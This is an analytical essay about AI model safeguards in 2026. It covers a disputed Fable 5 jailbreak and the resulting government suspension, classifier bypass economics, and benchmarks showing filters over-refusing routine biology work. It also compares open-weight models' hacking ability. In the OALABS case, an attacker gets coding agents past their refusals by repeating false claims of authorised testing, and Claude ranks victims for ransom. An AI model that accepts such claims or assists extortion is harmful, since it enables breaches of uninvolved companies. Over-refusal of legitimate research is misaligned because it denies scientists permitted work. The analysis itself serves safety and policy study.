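SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator claimed almost immediately to have "liberated" the model, and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It also distinguished between getting the model to answer requests it would normally refuse, which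 is possible with nearly all language models, and defeating the separate classifiers. It added that a review of recent use had found no case of anyone bypassing the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. This explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check the review.

### The suspension of June 2026

The more consequential claim came from Amazon, which is among Anthropic's largest investors, rents it computing power and sells competing models. On 11 June, two days after the launch, Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted cyber information out of Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among several technology leaders who raised concerns that week, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*. *Investor and Informant*, in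 the newsletter AI Central, puts the number of other companies at five or more and notes that the later order did not affect the rival models on Amazon's cloud service. Amazon's motives remain unclear. A source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's opinion, and Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security.

Accounts of the next day differ. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source close to Anthropic told Fortune that the company was given 90 minutes to withdraw it and had not been told earlier of a threat to national security. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, which collects these reports, adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow and did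 not open up the model as a whole. The two sides did not reach an agreement.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It was an export control, the legal tool governments use to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, and it covered every foreign national, including those Anthropic employed. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called it an escalation in the use of such controls. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone that evening. The programmer Willison (2026) reports in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that his script, which queried Fable 5 every minute, got its last answer shortly before 10 pm.

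In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company had seen a demonstration in which the bypass technique found a few minor flaws that were already public. It argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, hardly any developer could release a new one.

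The government has published much less of its reasoning than Anthropic has, but its caution is easier to defend than Anthropic's statement suggests. Anthropic had kept models of this class from the public until it had a filter for their dangerous capabilities, and within two days of the launch another company reported a way past that filter. No one can tell whether a bypass is narrow until someone has studied it, and Anthropic, which was best placed to study this one, had a great deal of money at stake. According to Semafor, officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the same technique. If they were right, waiting would have been dangerous. But Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said that officials had never raised it with the company.

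The breadth of the order is harder to defend. It shut out citizens of allied countries along with everyone else, and Jimmy Goodrich, an export-control specialist at the University of California, told Reuters it was "not well thought-out". It also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders in Project Glasswing, who had no cyber classifier to bypass.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic, Amazon and the government reviewed the evidence together. Weaker models had matched the result in Anthropic's own tests, so Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any capability unique to Mythos-class models.

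Anthropic nevertheless trained the new classifier, though it causes more false alarms for programmers. Its success rate of over 99% applies only to that one technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department's testing body, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the centre thought that of the old safeguards too, the suspension looks excessive in hindsight. But Anthropic made the centre's opinion public at a time when both sides had reason to be on good terms again.

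An outsider bypassed the classifier within days, as critics had predicted, but the practical damage came from the response, which left all the model's users without it for 18 days.

### Results since the return

In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which is more capable at hacking than Fable 5 and has updated classifiers. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 *System Card* (2026) reports that the new classifiers flagged every harmful example in a coverage test and blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5's had. Fable 5.1 did about as well as Fable 5 against an improved version of the automated attacker.

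The outside testing firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 with more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and did not obtain a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that all 11 consisted of help its policy allows. That may well be correct, but the company that writes the policy also decides which results count as failures. The exploit result is also limited to Fable 5.1 used alone, and a real attacker can take partial help from one model and finish the job with another.

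Anthropic states in the same document that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. This is weaker than its claim in June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. On the company's draft severity scale, a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack. A universal jailbreak that an expert team spent a month developing and then kept secret could therefore fall short of "critical".

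Fable 5.1 also lets everyone search source code for flaws. This was most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June, and that month's new classifier was meant to prevent it. Less than three months later, Anthropic no longer blocks this, although it still blocks writing exploits. On this point at least, the company was evidently sincere when it claimed that the June bypass had reached nothing very dangerous, and the government had been alarmed about a capability that is now available to all users.

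### Slow, costly and detectable

Anthropic answers the charge that every classifier fails by saying that it aims only to make bypass slow, costly and detectable. Locks and safes work on the same principle, and a safe is still useful even if an expert can open it in a few hours. But a burglar risks arrest the whole time he is working on a safe, while someone probing a classifier from another country may risk little more than a closed account.

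The claim that bypass is slow has the best support. AISI's figures and Anthropic's own tests both show that it takes far more effort than before. The practical effect depends on how many people are trying. Anthropic said the June recall affected hundreds of millions of people. If a model has 200 million users and one in a million spends ten hours looking for a bypass, those 200 people put in 2,000 hours, twice the length of the bounty that preceded Fable 5's launch. Most of them would be less skilled than the bounty's participants and they would get no prize for success, but they also wouldn't stop at the end of a test period.

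The effort needed to develop a jailbreak is a weaker barrier than it seems, because only the first attacker has to do the work. If someone spends 100 hours developing a universal jailbreak and posts it online, the next thousand users only have to copy it. The developer can also learn from the post what to repair, so a public jailbreak probably won't work for long. The worst case is a small group that finds a jailbreak and uses it quietly. Testers and hobbyists announce their jailbreaks but such a group would not, so the known bypasses may be a poor guide to the ones that matter most.

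Much therefore depends on detection, which is also the part of Anthropic's claim with the least public evidence. The company stores traffic, has opened a programme for researchers to report bypasses, and is creating a team to watch the reporting channels around the clock. But the government learned of the June technique through Amazon, and when the order arrived, Anthropic could name only the report it believed had prompted it. That gives little reason for confidence in its monitoring, although a few researchers asking a model to repair code would hardly have looked like an attack.

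The June repair is one real example of how long a fix takes. Eighteen days passed between the order and the announcement of the new classifier, compared with the five days assumed in the hospital example. Some of that time was spent on negotiation, and there was less need to hurry because the model was offline. Anthropic now promises to start deploying countermeasures to the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity, but nobody outside the company has yet seen it do this under pressure.

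Human hours may also become a poor measure of how hard a classifier is to bypass. The experts who broke the earlier version of the constitutional classifiers used automated tools, and Anthropic's own automated attacker is a language model that tries again whenever a classifier blocks it. As such models get better and cheaper, attackers can pay for computing instead of spending weeks on skilled work. Developers can run the same automated attacks first and train their classifiers on the results, as Anthropic already does. They can also see inside the classifier, but an attacker needs only one serious hole that they missed.

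## Whether a request reveals what it is for

A jailbreak disguises a request that the classifier would otherwise catch. Some attackers need no disguise, because an honest user would ask for the same thing in the same words. A penetration tester and a criminal hacker may both ask a model to find a way into a particular mail server and prove that it works. Only the tester has a contract with the server's owner, but nothing in the request shows this.

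Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 1,000 people send that request in a month, of whom 990 are testers and 10 are burglars. A classifier that reads only the words has to treat them all alike. If it allows the request, it helps 10 burglars, and if it blocks the request, it turns away 990 testers. In general, let p(x) be the share of all requests that have the wording x, and q(x) the share of people sending x who mean harm. Even a classifier that understands every word perfectly will then make errors at a rate of at least

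E = Σ p(x) · min{q(x), 1 − q(x)}

Better training can remove errors that come from misreading a request, but it can't push the total below E.

The two kinds of error also differ in cost. If helping an attacker costs H and blocking an honest user costs B, the developer should block a request whenever

q(x) > B / (B + H)

If H is 100 times B, the threshold for blocking is just under 1%, so the mail-server request is almost exactly at the threshold. If H is a million times B, one attacker among a million users is enough to justify a block. Fallback routing lowers B because a blocked tester still gets some answer, so it is justified at a lower level of suspicion than an outright refusal.

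Biology has the same ambiguity with a much larger H. As Anthropic points out in explaining its biology safeguards, scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Captopril, a high blood pressure drug, came from work that isolated the toxic parts of a snake venom. A weapons programme might ask for help with either task in the same terms.

### Why the model lacks the context

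In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a request often does not reveal what it is for. A phishing email may read exactly like an ordinary one, in which a colleague mentions a deadline and asks the recipient to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never sees, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They argue that biology is similar because most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about general laboratory work. A propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context afterwards.

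They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user wants them for. They originally also listed sexual images of adults made without consent, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that the model can't know whether the person consented. They still think refusing all nude images is a worthwhile trade. In the terms used above, B is small for nude images and very large for email. Ambiguity alone therefore doesn't settle whether a developer should block something.

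Narayanan and Kapoor show that some error is unavoidable, but their argument can't establish how much. Their examples are mostly single pieces of text. An attack that takes hundreds of steps reveals more about its purpose, and an AI agent, a model that carries out a task itself using software tools, also receives information about the systems it is working on.

### The OALABS case

In June 2026, malware researchers at OALABS published an unusually full record of such an attack. Someone had broken into a server and was using Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, to attack other companies from it. The server's owner noticed, copied the intruder's working directory and passed it to OALABS. The directory contained more than 1,000 agent sessions, including the attacker's prompts and the models' reasoning.

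The files document breaches of at least 14 companies, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). The attacker often typed little more than "recon this" and left Claude to look for exposed services, write the exploit and collect the data. He was not an expert, and he once had Claude edit a CV that contained his full name. The logs don't show whether he made any money.

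Claude flagged nine policy violations in all those sessions and Codex flagged one. The attacker said he was doing authorised security testing, and when a model objected, he repeated the claim in milder words. Uren reports that this worked every time. OALABS Research writes in *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* that the only difference between a legitimate test and a ransomware attack is often "who pays for the report". Claude's safeguards also interrupted the OALABS researchers several times while they were building a tool to analyse the logs.

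The attacker used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were at least a generation old by then and had weaker safeguards than Fable 5. Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to redirect requests for exploit-writing and penetration testing whether or not the user claims to have permission. The claim of permission that worked on Opus 4.5 should therefore fail against them. But the classifiers would send the request to Opus 4.8, a newer model than the one that helped breach 14 companies, so the outcome would depend heavily on Opus 4.8's own safeguards.

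Some of his requests did reveal his purpose. Most of the flags came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data, and the models often recognised that an authorised tester would have no reason to sell it. He eventually got a list of strategies anyway, including extortion. In one session Claude wrote a report titled "Goldmine" that ranked the victims by how much ransom they might pay. His purpose was easy to guess from that report, even without seeing a contract. At this stage Claude had the evidence and failed to act on it, a fault that better safeguards could correct.

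The case doesn't seem unique. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes prompt histories that Cisco's Talos group collected after other hackers accidentally left them exposed online. In these histories, hackers of all skill levels found flaws and developed attacks, mostly with closed models whose safeguards they easily got past. Both collections come from people who made mistakes, so they may not be good evidence of what careful attackers do.

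### Refusals in biology

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin et al., 2026) tests more systematically how much safeguards react to a request's wording. The benchmark gives AI agents 61 routine tasks based on published research, many of which contain alarming terms. One asks for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as a scientist developing an antivenom might. Another 46 tasks, called red-team tasks, have ordinary wording and a hidden danger, usually in an attached file. One asks how to produce and purify a protein that an agent can identify as a toxin only by inspecting its sequence.

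The researchers ran every task three times on each of 16 combinations of model and harness, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the dangerous ones, and nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often. Most refusals came from the companies' filters before the model had done any reasoning. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model declined another 4%.

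The researchers wrote the dangerous tasks to avoid obvious warning words, so any filter that relies on vocabulary was bound to do badly. The results therefore don't show that these companies block harmless biology more often than dangerous biology in everyday use. The correlation between the two refusal rates is more informative. It was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match, so systems that refused more of the dangerous tasks also tended to refuse more of the legitimate ones. The systems differed much more in how much they blocked than in how well they told the two kinds apart.

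The test included Opus 4.8, Fable 5's original fallback in biology, but not Fable 5 itself. Several of the researchers, including both lead authors, work for the biotech companies American Wetware and LatchBio, which have an interest in fewer refusals.

These failures also differ from the problem of the tester and the burglar, because the evidence of danger was in the file and a system that read the file properly could have found it. When Wintermute and colleagues asked the models to judge a task instead of performing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 13% before. That is a small gain from a small sample, since the filters had blocked so many tasks before the models could judge them.

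LatchBio's follow-up, *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, tested six freely available classifiers on 73 of the tasks. Llama Guard 4 caught the most threats, 76%, but also blocked 55% of the legitimate work. Nemotron accepted 88% of the legitimate work but caught only 9% of the threats. The legitimate tasks blocked most often, such as a plan to control malaria by altering mosquitoes' genes, all named a disease or a well-known hazard. These classifiers had no tools for analysing sequences, and many were trained for general purposes, so their results are a poor guide to how Anthropic's classifiers perform.

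Results look better when a request's wording reveals the danger. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, with 398 high-risk requests and 144 benign ones. The Beam model refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests, the second-highest rate among 13 models, and accepted only slightly fewer benign requests than the others. So some models can separate the two kinds better than others, though Beam still answered more than a third of the high-risk requests.

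### Blocking the whole category

A developer can block every request of an ambiguous kind instead of guessing who is asking. Anthropic did this with almost all biology requests at Fable 5's launch, on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus after the August update. For hacking, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists searching compiled programs for flaws among the tasks that go to Opus.

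However, Fable 5.1 will search source code, the human-readable version of a program. This may work as a rough test of ownership, because a company has the source code of its own products while an attacker often has only the compiled version. The test fails for open-source software, whose source code anyone can read.

A developer that blocks a whole category of requests still can't tell a security tester from a burglar. It refuses both, so all its errors fall on testers, which is tolerable only if there aren't too many of them.

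The limits of a risky category are also hard to define. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes attackers who break a harmful question into mundane ones. Someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system can ask which features of its surface human antibodies recognise, and a biology student might ask the same question. To stop such attacks, the developer would have to block ordinary biology, as Fable 5's first classifier nearly did.

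### Watching the whole account

A hundred requests from one account may reveal a purpose that no single request does. Narayanan and Kapoor think identifying malicious users afterwards is far easier than judging each query as it arrives, because an analyst can look at everything the account has done and may also have evidence of a real attack.

A single suspicious request can be weak evidence that an account is malicious. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, and an attacker is twice as likely as an honest user to send a certain kind of request. One such request raises the chance that the account is malicious to only about 1 in 500. Ten of them, if each is independent evidence, multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the chance to about 1 in 2. But real requests aren't independent. A penetration tester's requests all look suspicious for the same innocent reason, so ten of them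 are much weaker evidence than the arithmetic suggests.

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule exists for this kind of analysis. Anthropic says it can use the stored conversations to detect someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. By default its staff can't read these conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can in certain cases, such as after an automated system flags possible harm.

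This kind of monitoring has caught serious attackers. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity and traced it to a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code against about thirty targets, including government agencies, and had broken into a few of them before monitoring caught it. Monitoring is much more useful against attackers who need the model's help for weeks than against someone who needs one dangerous answer about a pathogen.

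The data retention requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1 reduced every customer's privacy. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models because storing their data would have broken privacy rules. In September 2026 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that keeps the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud storage. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack.

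Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that the new system sends alerts to the customer and that nobody at Anthropic reads them. That should work against a dishonest employee or an outsider with a stolen password, because the customer wants to stop them too. But if the customer is the attacker, the alerts only reach the person misusing the model. Anthropic can reduce this risk by choosing carefully which businesses are eligible.

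An attacker can also spread the work over many accounts. Anthropic says companies copying its models through distillation often use thousands of fake accounts. Monitoring an account therefore works best when the developer knows who is behind it.

### Matching credentials to risk

Wybitul observes that today's safeguards infer a user's purpose from the text, which the user writes and can falsify. He proposes that they also use facts that are harder to fake. The developer would define risk categories, such as advanced virology, and publish the credentials required for each. A classifier would assign the model's answer to a category, and the system would check whether the user has the required credentials.

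He suggests starting with two tiers. Everyday questions and general programming would need no verification. For advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced hacking, a user would need an email address at a recognised organisation and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for it. The model would answer borderline requests while the system kept more detailed logs, and the model would refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone. The proposal includes no experiment, so the "will solve" in the title is a prediction.

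Its logic is sound, however, and the mail-server example shows what it could achieve. Suppose 600 of the 990 testers get verified, and one of the 10 burglars steals a tester's login. If the developer helps only verified users, it turns away 390 testers and helps one burglar. If it instead chose which users to turn away at random, and turned away the same number of testers, it would help about six burglars.

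OpenAI's safeguards already depend heavily on who the user is. GPT-6 Astra writes demonstration exploits far more readily under Daybreak Blue, a setting for authorised defenders. The company also verifies security professionals through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

Anthropic's equivalent has three levels, called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, asks an organisation to identify itself, describe its security work and confirm that it has certain protections in place. Anthropic then assigns the highest level it thinks justified, and aims to reply within seven business days. It reviews every applicant for Specialized Access in depth with the US government. Its usage policy still applies in full to approved users. Cycode, a security company in the programme, notes that the restrictions on activities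 such as writing ransomware cannot be adjusted.

The Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biologists. Members use the Mythos model with biology safeguards designed for professional research, while the model's other safeguards stay on. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. By the release of Mythos 5.2, any life scientist could apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

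### What verification costs

Honest penetration testers may find it hard to get into the cyber programme. Approval covers work on an organisation's own code and systems, so a firm that tests its customers' networks has to apply separately for each service it offers. Independent researchers can get only Defense Access, the lowest level. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and it considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Each restriction has a plausible reason, but together they favour large American institutions over equally honest people who work alone or abroad.

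Wybitul admits that his proposal would make access unequal, reduce privacy and add friction. The users with the best evidence of good intentions give up the most information, because members of Anthropic's cyber programme tell the company who they are and what they work on, and by default have to accept data retention.

Attackers can also steal credentials. The Claude installation in the OALABS case came from a software developer who used it to build websites. In February 2026, someone broke into the developer's server and copied everything. The attacker's files contained other stolen installations too, so he probably worked this way routinely. Anthropic's September threat report (2026) describes another attacker, a political activist who used stolen API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach a model) to carry on a campaign against several victims. A verified account would be much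 more valuable to steal than a web developer's.

Anthropic requires customers with Defense Access to adopt a phishing-resistant login method and stop using API keys by 15 December 2026. Until then, their keys expire every seven days, so the keys in a stolen copy of an installation would stop working within a week. These rules offer less protection against an intruder who uses the model from the customer's own machine.

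A well-funded group may not need to steal anything, because it can set up a security company, bribe an employee or recruit someone who already has access. Credentials show who a person is and where they work, which is good evidence of intent for most people but not for insiders. Credentials are least useful against the states that worry Anthropic most in biology, because a weapons programme can employ real virologists at a real institute. Anthropic could refuse every institute whose government might force it to share access, as Anthropic may already do in cybersecurity, but that would also exclude vaccine researchers in the same country.

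## Whether attackers can get the same capability elsewhere

A hacker whom Anthropic refuses to verify can still download another company's model. If that model hacks as well as Fable 5, the quality of Fable 5's classifier makes no difference to him. For hacking, the evidence from 2026 mostly supports the critics' premise that somebody will soon release an equal model without effective safeguards. Within five months of Mythos Preview's announcement, an open-weight model nearly matched it on a demanding test of building exploits. There is much less evidence either way for biology.

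### How a capability spreads

The most direct alternative for attackers is an open-weight model. On 16 June 2026, a week after Fable 5's launch, the Beijing company Z.ai published the parameters, or weights, of GLM-5.2. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, reports that the model refused most requests with a plainly malicious purpose but did not refuse any of ten exploit-building tasks. A model's refusals are also easy to remove once its weights are public. Anthropic did this with GLM-5.3, the successor that Z.ai released in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the altered model refused less and still performed most of its normal tasks.

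Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models.

A rival may also sell access to an equally strong model and guard it less well. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that Anthropic expects many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had already beaten Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on Chrome's code engine. OpenAI reserves GPT-5.6's strongest cyber features for vetted users, but an attacker can try every strong model and needs only one with a poor safeguard. Access restrictions can also fail. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* mentions that at least one group gained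 unauthorised access to Mythos through an Anthropic vendor.

Distillation, in which a company trains its model on a stronger one's answers, can help a rival catch up sooner. Just Security partly credits distillation for how quickly Chinese companies have matched American models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert is more doubtful. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an Interconnects essay written the week Mythos was announced, he says he thinks distillation helps open models keep pace on benchmarks to some extent, though not necessarily by much. Neither source includes a measurement of the effect.

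Routing should reduce what a rival can copy, because a model trained on the answers to exploit requests learns from Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5. But Lambert guesses that a model can acquire most hacking ability by becoming superhuman at coding, and Fable 5 answers ordinary coding questions itself. If he is right, a rival could copy much of the relevant skill from answers that the cyber classifier is not designed to block. Anthropic's separate distillation classifier would then be the main obstacle.

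A company can also make its model much better at hacking with more training of its own. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and only expanded the later stage of training, with more tasks, environments and computing power. By Z.ai's own figures, the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4% in the two months between the releases. Z.ai said the model's hacking ability had grown faster than it expected. A government that looked only for huge new training runs would have missed GLM-5.3, which weakens Toner's suggestion that governments can monitor frontier development because so few companies can afford it.

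Better software around the model can close some of the remaining distance. The security company Semgrep tested how well models find a common flaw in which a website fails to check whether a user may open a record. (Someone changes the number in the address of his own invoice and sees another customer's.) Semgrep graded them by F1, which combines P, the share of reported flaws that are real, with R, the share of real flaws that the model reports:

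F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

SC Media reports that GLM-5.2 scored 39% with a plain prompt, while the best Claude model scored 37% in Anthropic's own coding tool. In a harness Semgrep built for this kind of search, Opus 4.8 scored 53% and GPT-5.5 scored 61%. The harness therefore made far more difference than the choice between GLM-5.2 and Claude. Semgrep warned that the results came from one run on one kind of flaw.

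Aspen Digital describes how the security researcher Niels Provos used a harness to replicate Mythos's findings with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, two older, publicly available models. The Japanese company Sakana AI sells a system that divides work among several models and switches to another when one becomes restricted. Sakana advertises the system as offering frontier ability without the risk of export controls.

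Exploiting a flaw takes much more than finding it, however. Before GLM-5.3 came out, Semgrep's technology chief, Drew Dennison, told SC Media that Mythos's real strength was turning a suspected flaw into a working exploit at scale, and that "nothing open-weight is close to that".

### How far behind open models are

Most estimates of the lag use the same calculation. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes it as

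gap = D − T

where D is the release date of an open model and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. A lag of four months therefore means that the open model equals a closed one from four months ago.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability score. In October 2025 it found that open-weight models lagged the most capable models by an average of three months, or about 7 points. In May 2026 it found a lag of four months and 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These figures measure general ability, and the lag in hacking ability could be different.

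*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from exercises for people with no security training to problems that usually require a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, also a Chinese open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

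AISI also ran each model ten times through a simulated company network with about 20 machines and 32 steps between the first foothold and the goal, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than even the weaker Sonnet 4.5. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks to test on. Both kinds of test together gave a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI used a partly different set of tests and also placed GLM-5.2's hacking ability near that of Opus 4.6.

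Neither agency had yet seen an open model that came near Mythos Preview. ExploitBench scores show how quickly this changed. For each flaw, the benchmark awards up to 16 points for results ranging from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. The score is the percentage of points won.

| Model | Who can use it | ExploitBench score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone, from June | 21.4% | CAISI |
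| Kimi K3 | Open-weight model, announced in July | 32% | CAISI |
| Opus 4.8 | Public; Fable 5's cyber fallback | 38.1% | CAISI, with outer safeguards off |
| GPT-5.5 | Public | 40.7% | CAISI, with outer safeguards off |
| GLM-5.3 | Anyone, from about the end of August | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Mythos Preview | Vetted defenders, from April | 57.2% | CAISI, with outer safeguards off |

Z.ai's figure comes from a test of its own product, but Anthropic has checked it. In 410 attempts at the same benchmark, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if governments worry about open models. But the result also weakens Anthropic's claim to be guarding an unusual capability, so it is more credible than most of the company's statements about its rivals. On another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program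 in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had never succeeded.

A broader measure gives a longer lag. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index of hacking ability. Epoch AI had built the index for *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* from about fifteen benchmarks, most of them on exploit-building. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release, that lag puts it level with models from about February, before Mythos Preview existed. GLM-5.3 has most likely caught up with Mythos Preview in some kinds of exploit-building but trails it elsewhere. Mythos Preview is also no longer Anthropic's best model, so Fable 5 without its classifiers may still be well ahead of GLM-5.3.

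None of these measurements covers biology, and AISI explicitly warns against applying its results to other fields. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, but it did not check whether the answers were correct. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, Opus 4.8 90.9% and Mythos Preview 92.9%. The open model evidently knows about as much exam-level science as the closed ones. But Anthropic is worried about long research projects, and multiple-choice questions are a poor test of those. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's simulated intelligence and weapons-development tasks, where open models typically scored between its mid-range Sonnet models and the Mythos class.

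### Why the lag in real attacks may differ

Open models may take longer to match today's best closed models than they took to match earlier ones. On the index yaroslavvb used, GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Fable 5, already on sale, scored 60. If progress is even, open models should reach 60 a few months later, but if the closed frontier has just jumped, catching up could take much longer. AISI noted that it couldn't predict from its July figure whether open models would reproduce Mythos Preview's jump. GLM-5.3 reproduced it on one benchmark within weeks.

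Public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private tests, whose questions developers can't train on, and finds that the public ones understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's May figure of four months, the lag would be nearly eight. According to the same analysis, private tests could overstate the lag, because the people who run them often rent open models from outside companies, and a badly configured copy would score too low. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

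ExploitBench also has a defect in that two models with the same score may have quite different skills. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, models earned their points through the flaw the task intended in only 36% to 83% of cases, depending on the model. In the other cases they got in another way, which would serve an attacker just as well.

AISI's simulated networks have no defenders, no monitoring software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model whose attacks are easy to detect can do well there and still fail against a real company. Other test conditions held the open models back. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of them, but a criminal who specialises in one kind of attack would.

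Cost also matters, because an attacker has to run the weights he downloads. Lambert roughly estimated in April that a model the size of Mythos would need about 100 high-end chips at around $10,000 a day, which would keep it out of most people's reach. But the open models that have caught up so far are cheap to use. AISI estimated that a full run through its simulated network cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Anthropic used the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash to combine two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working exploit. This took eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40.

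Epoch AI came closest to a real attack with its test on the Firefox browser, published at the end of October. Fixes for Firefox flaws appear in its public source code before users receive the update. Researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of the browser and the later code changes. The model identified which changes were security fixes and built an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a certain web page. It succeeded against all six Firefox releases from mid-September to late October, and each attack cost about $1,000. The Russian-language *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) adds that each attack took 12 to 48 hours and also relied on an unpublished flaw that the model found by itself. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has since fixed that flaw. GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome, even though the researchers spent about $100,000 on the attempt.

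The Firefox results make it hard to keep arguing that open models are good only at puzzles, since Firefox has a serious security team. But open models failed against Chrome, so whether attackers can get the same capability elsewhere depends heavily on the target. A single estimate of the lag in months hides this difference, because attackers already have the capability for some targets and may wait a long time for it on others.

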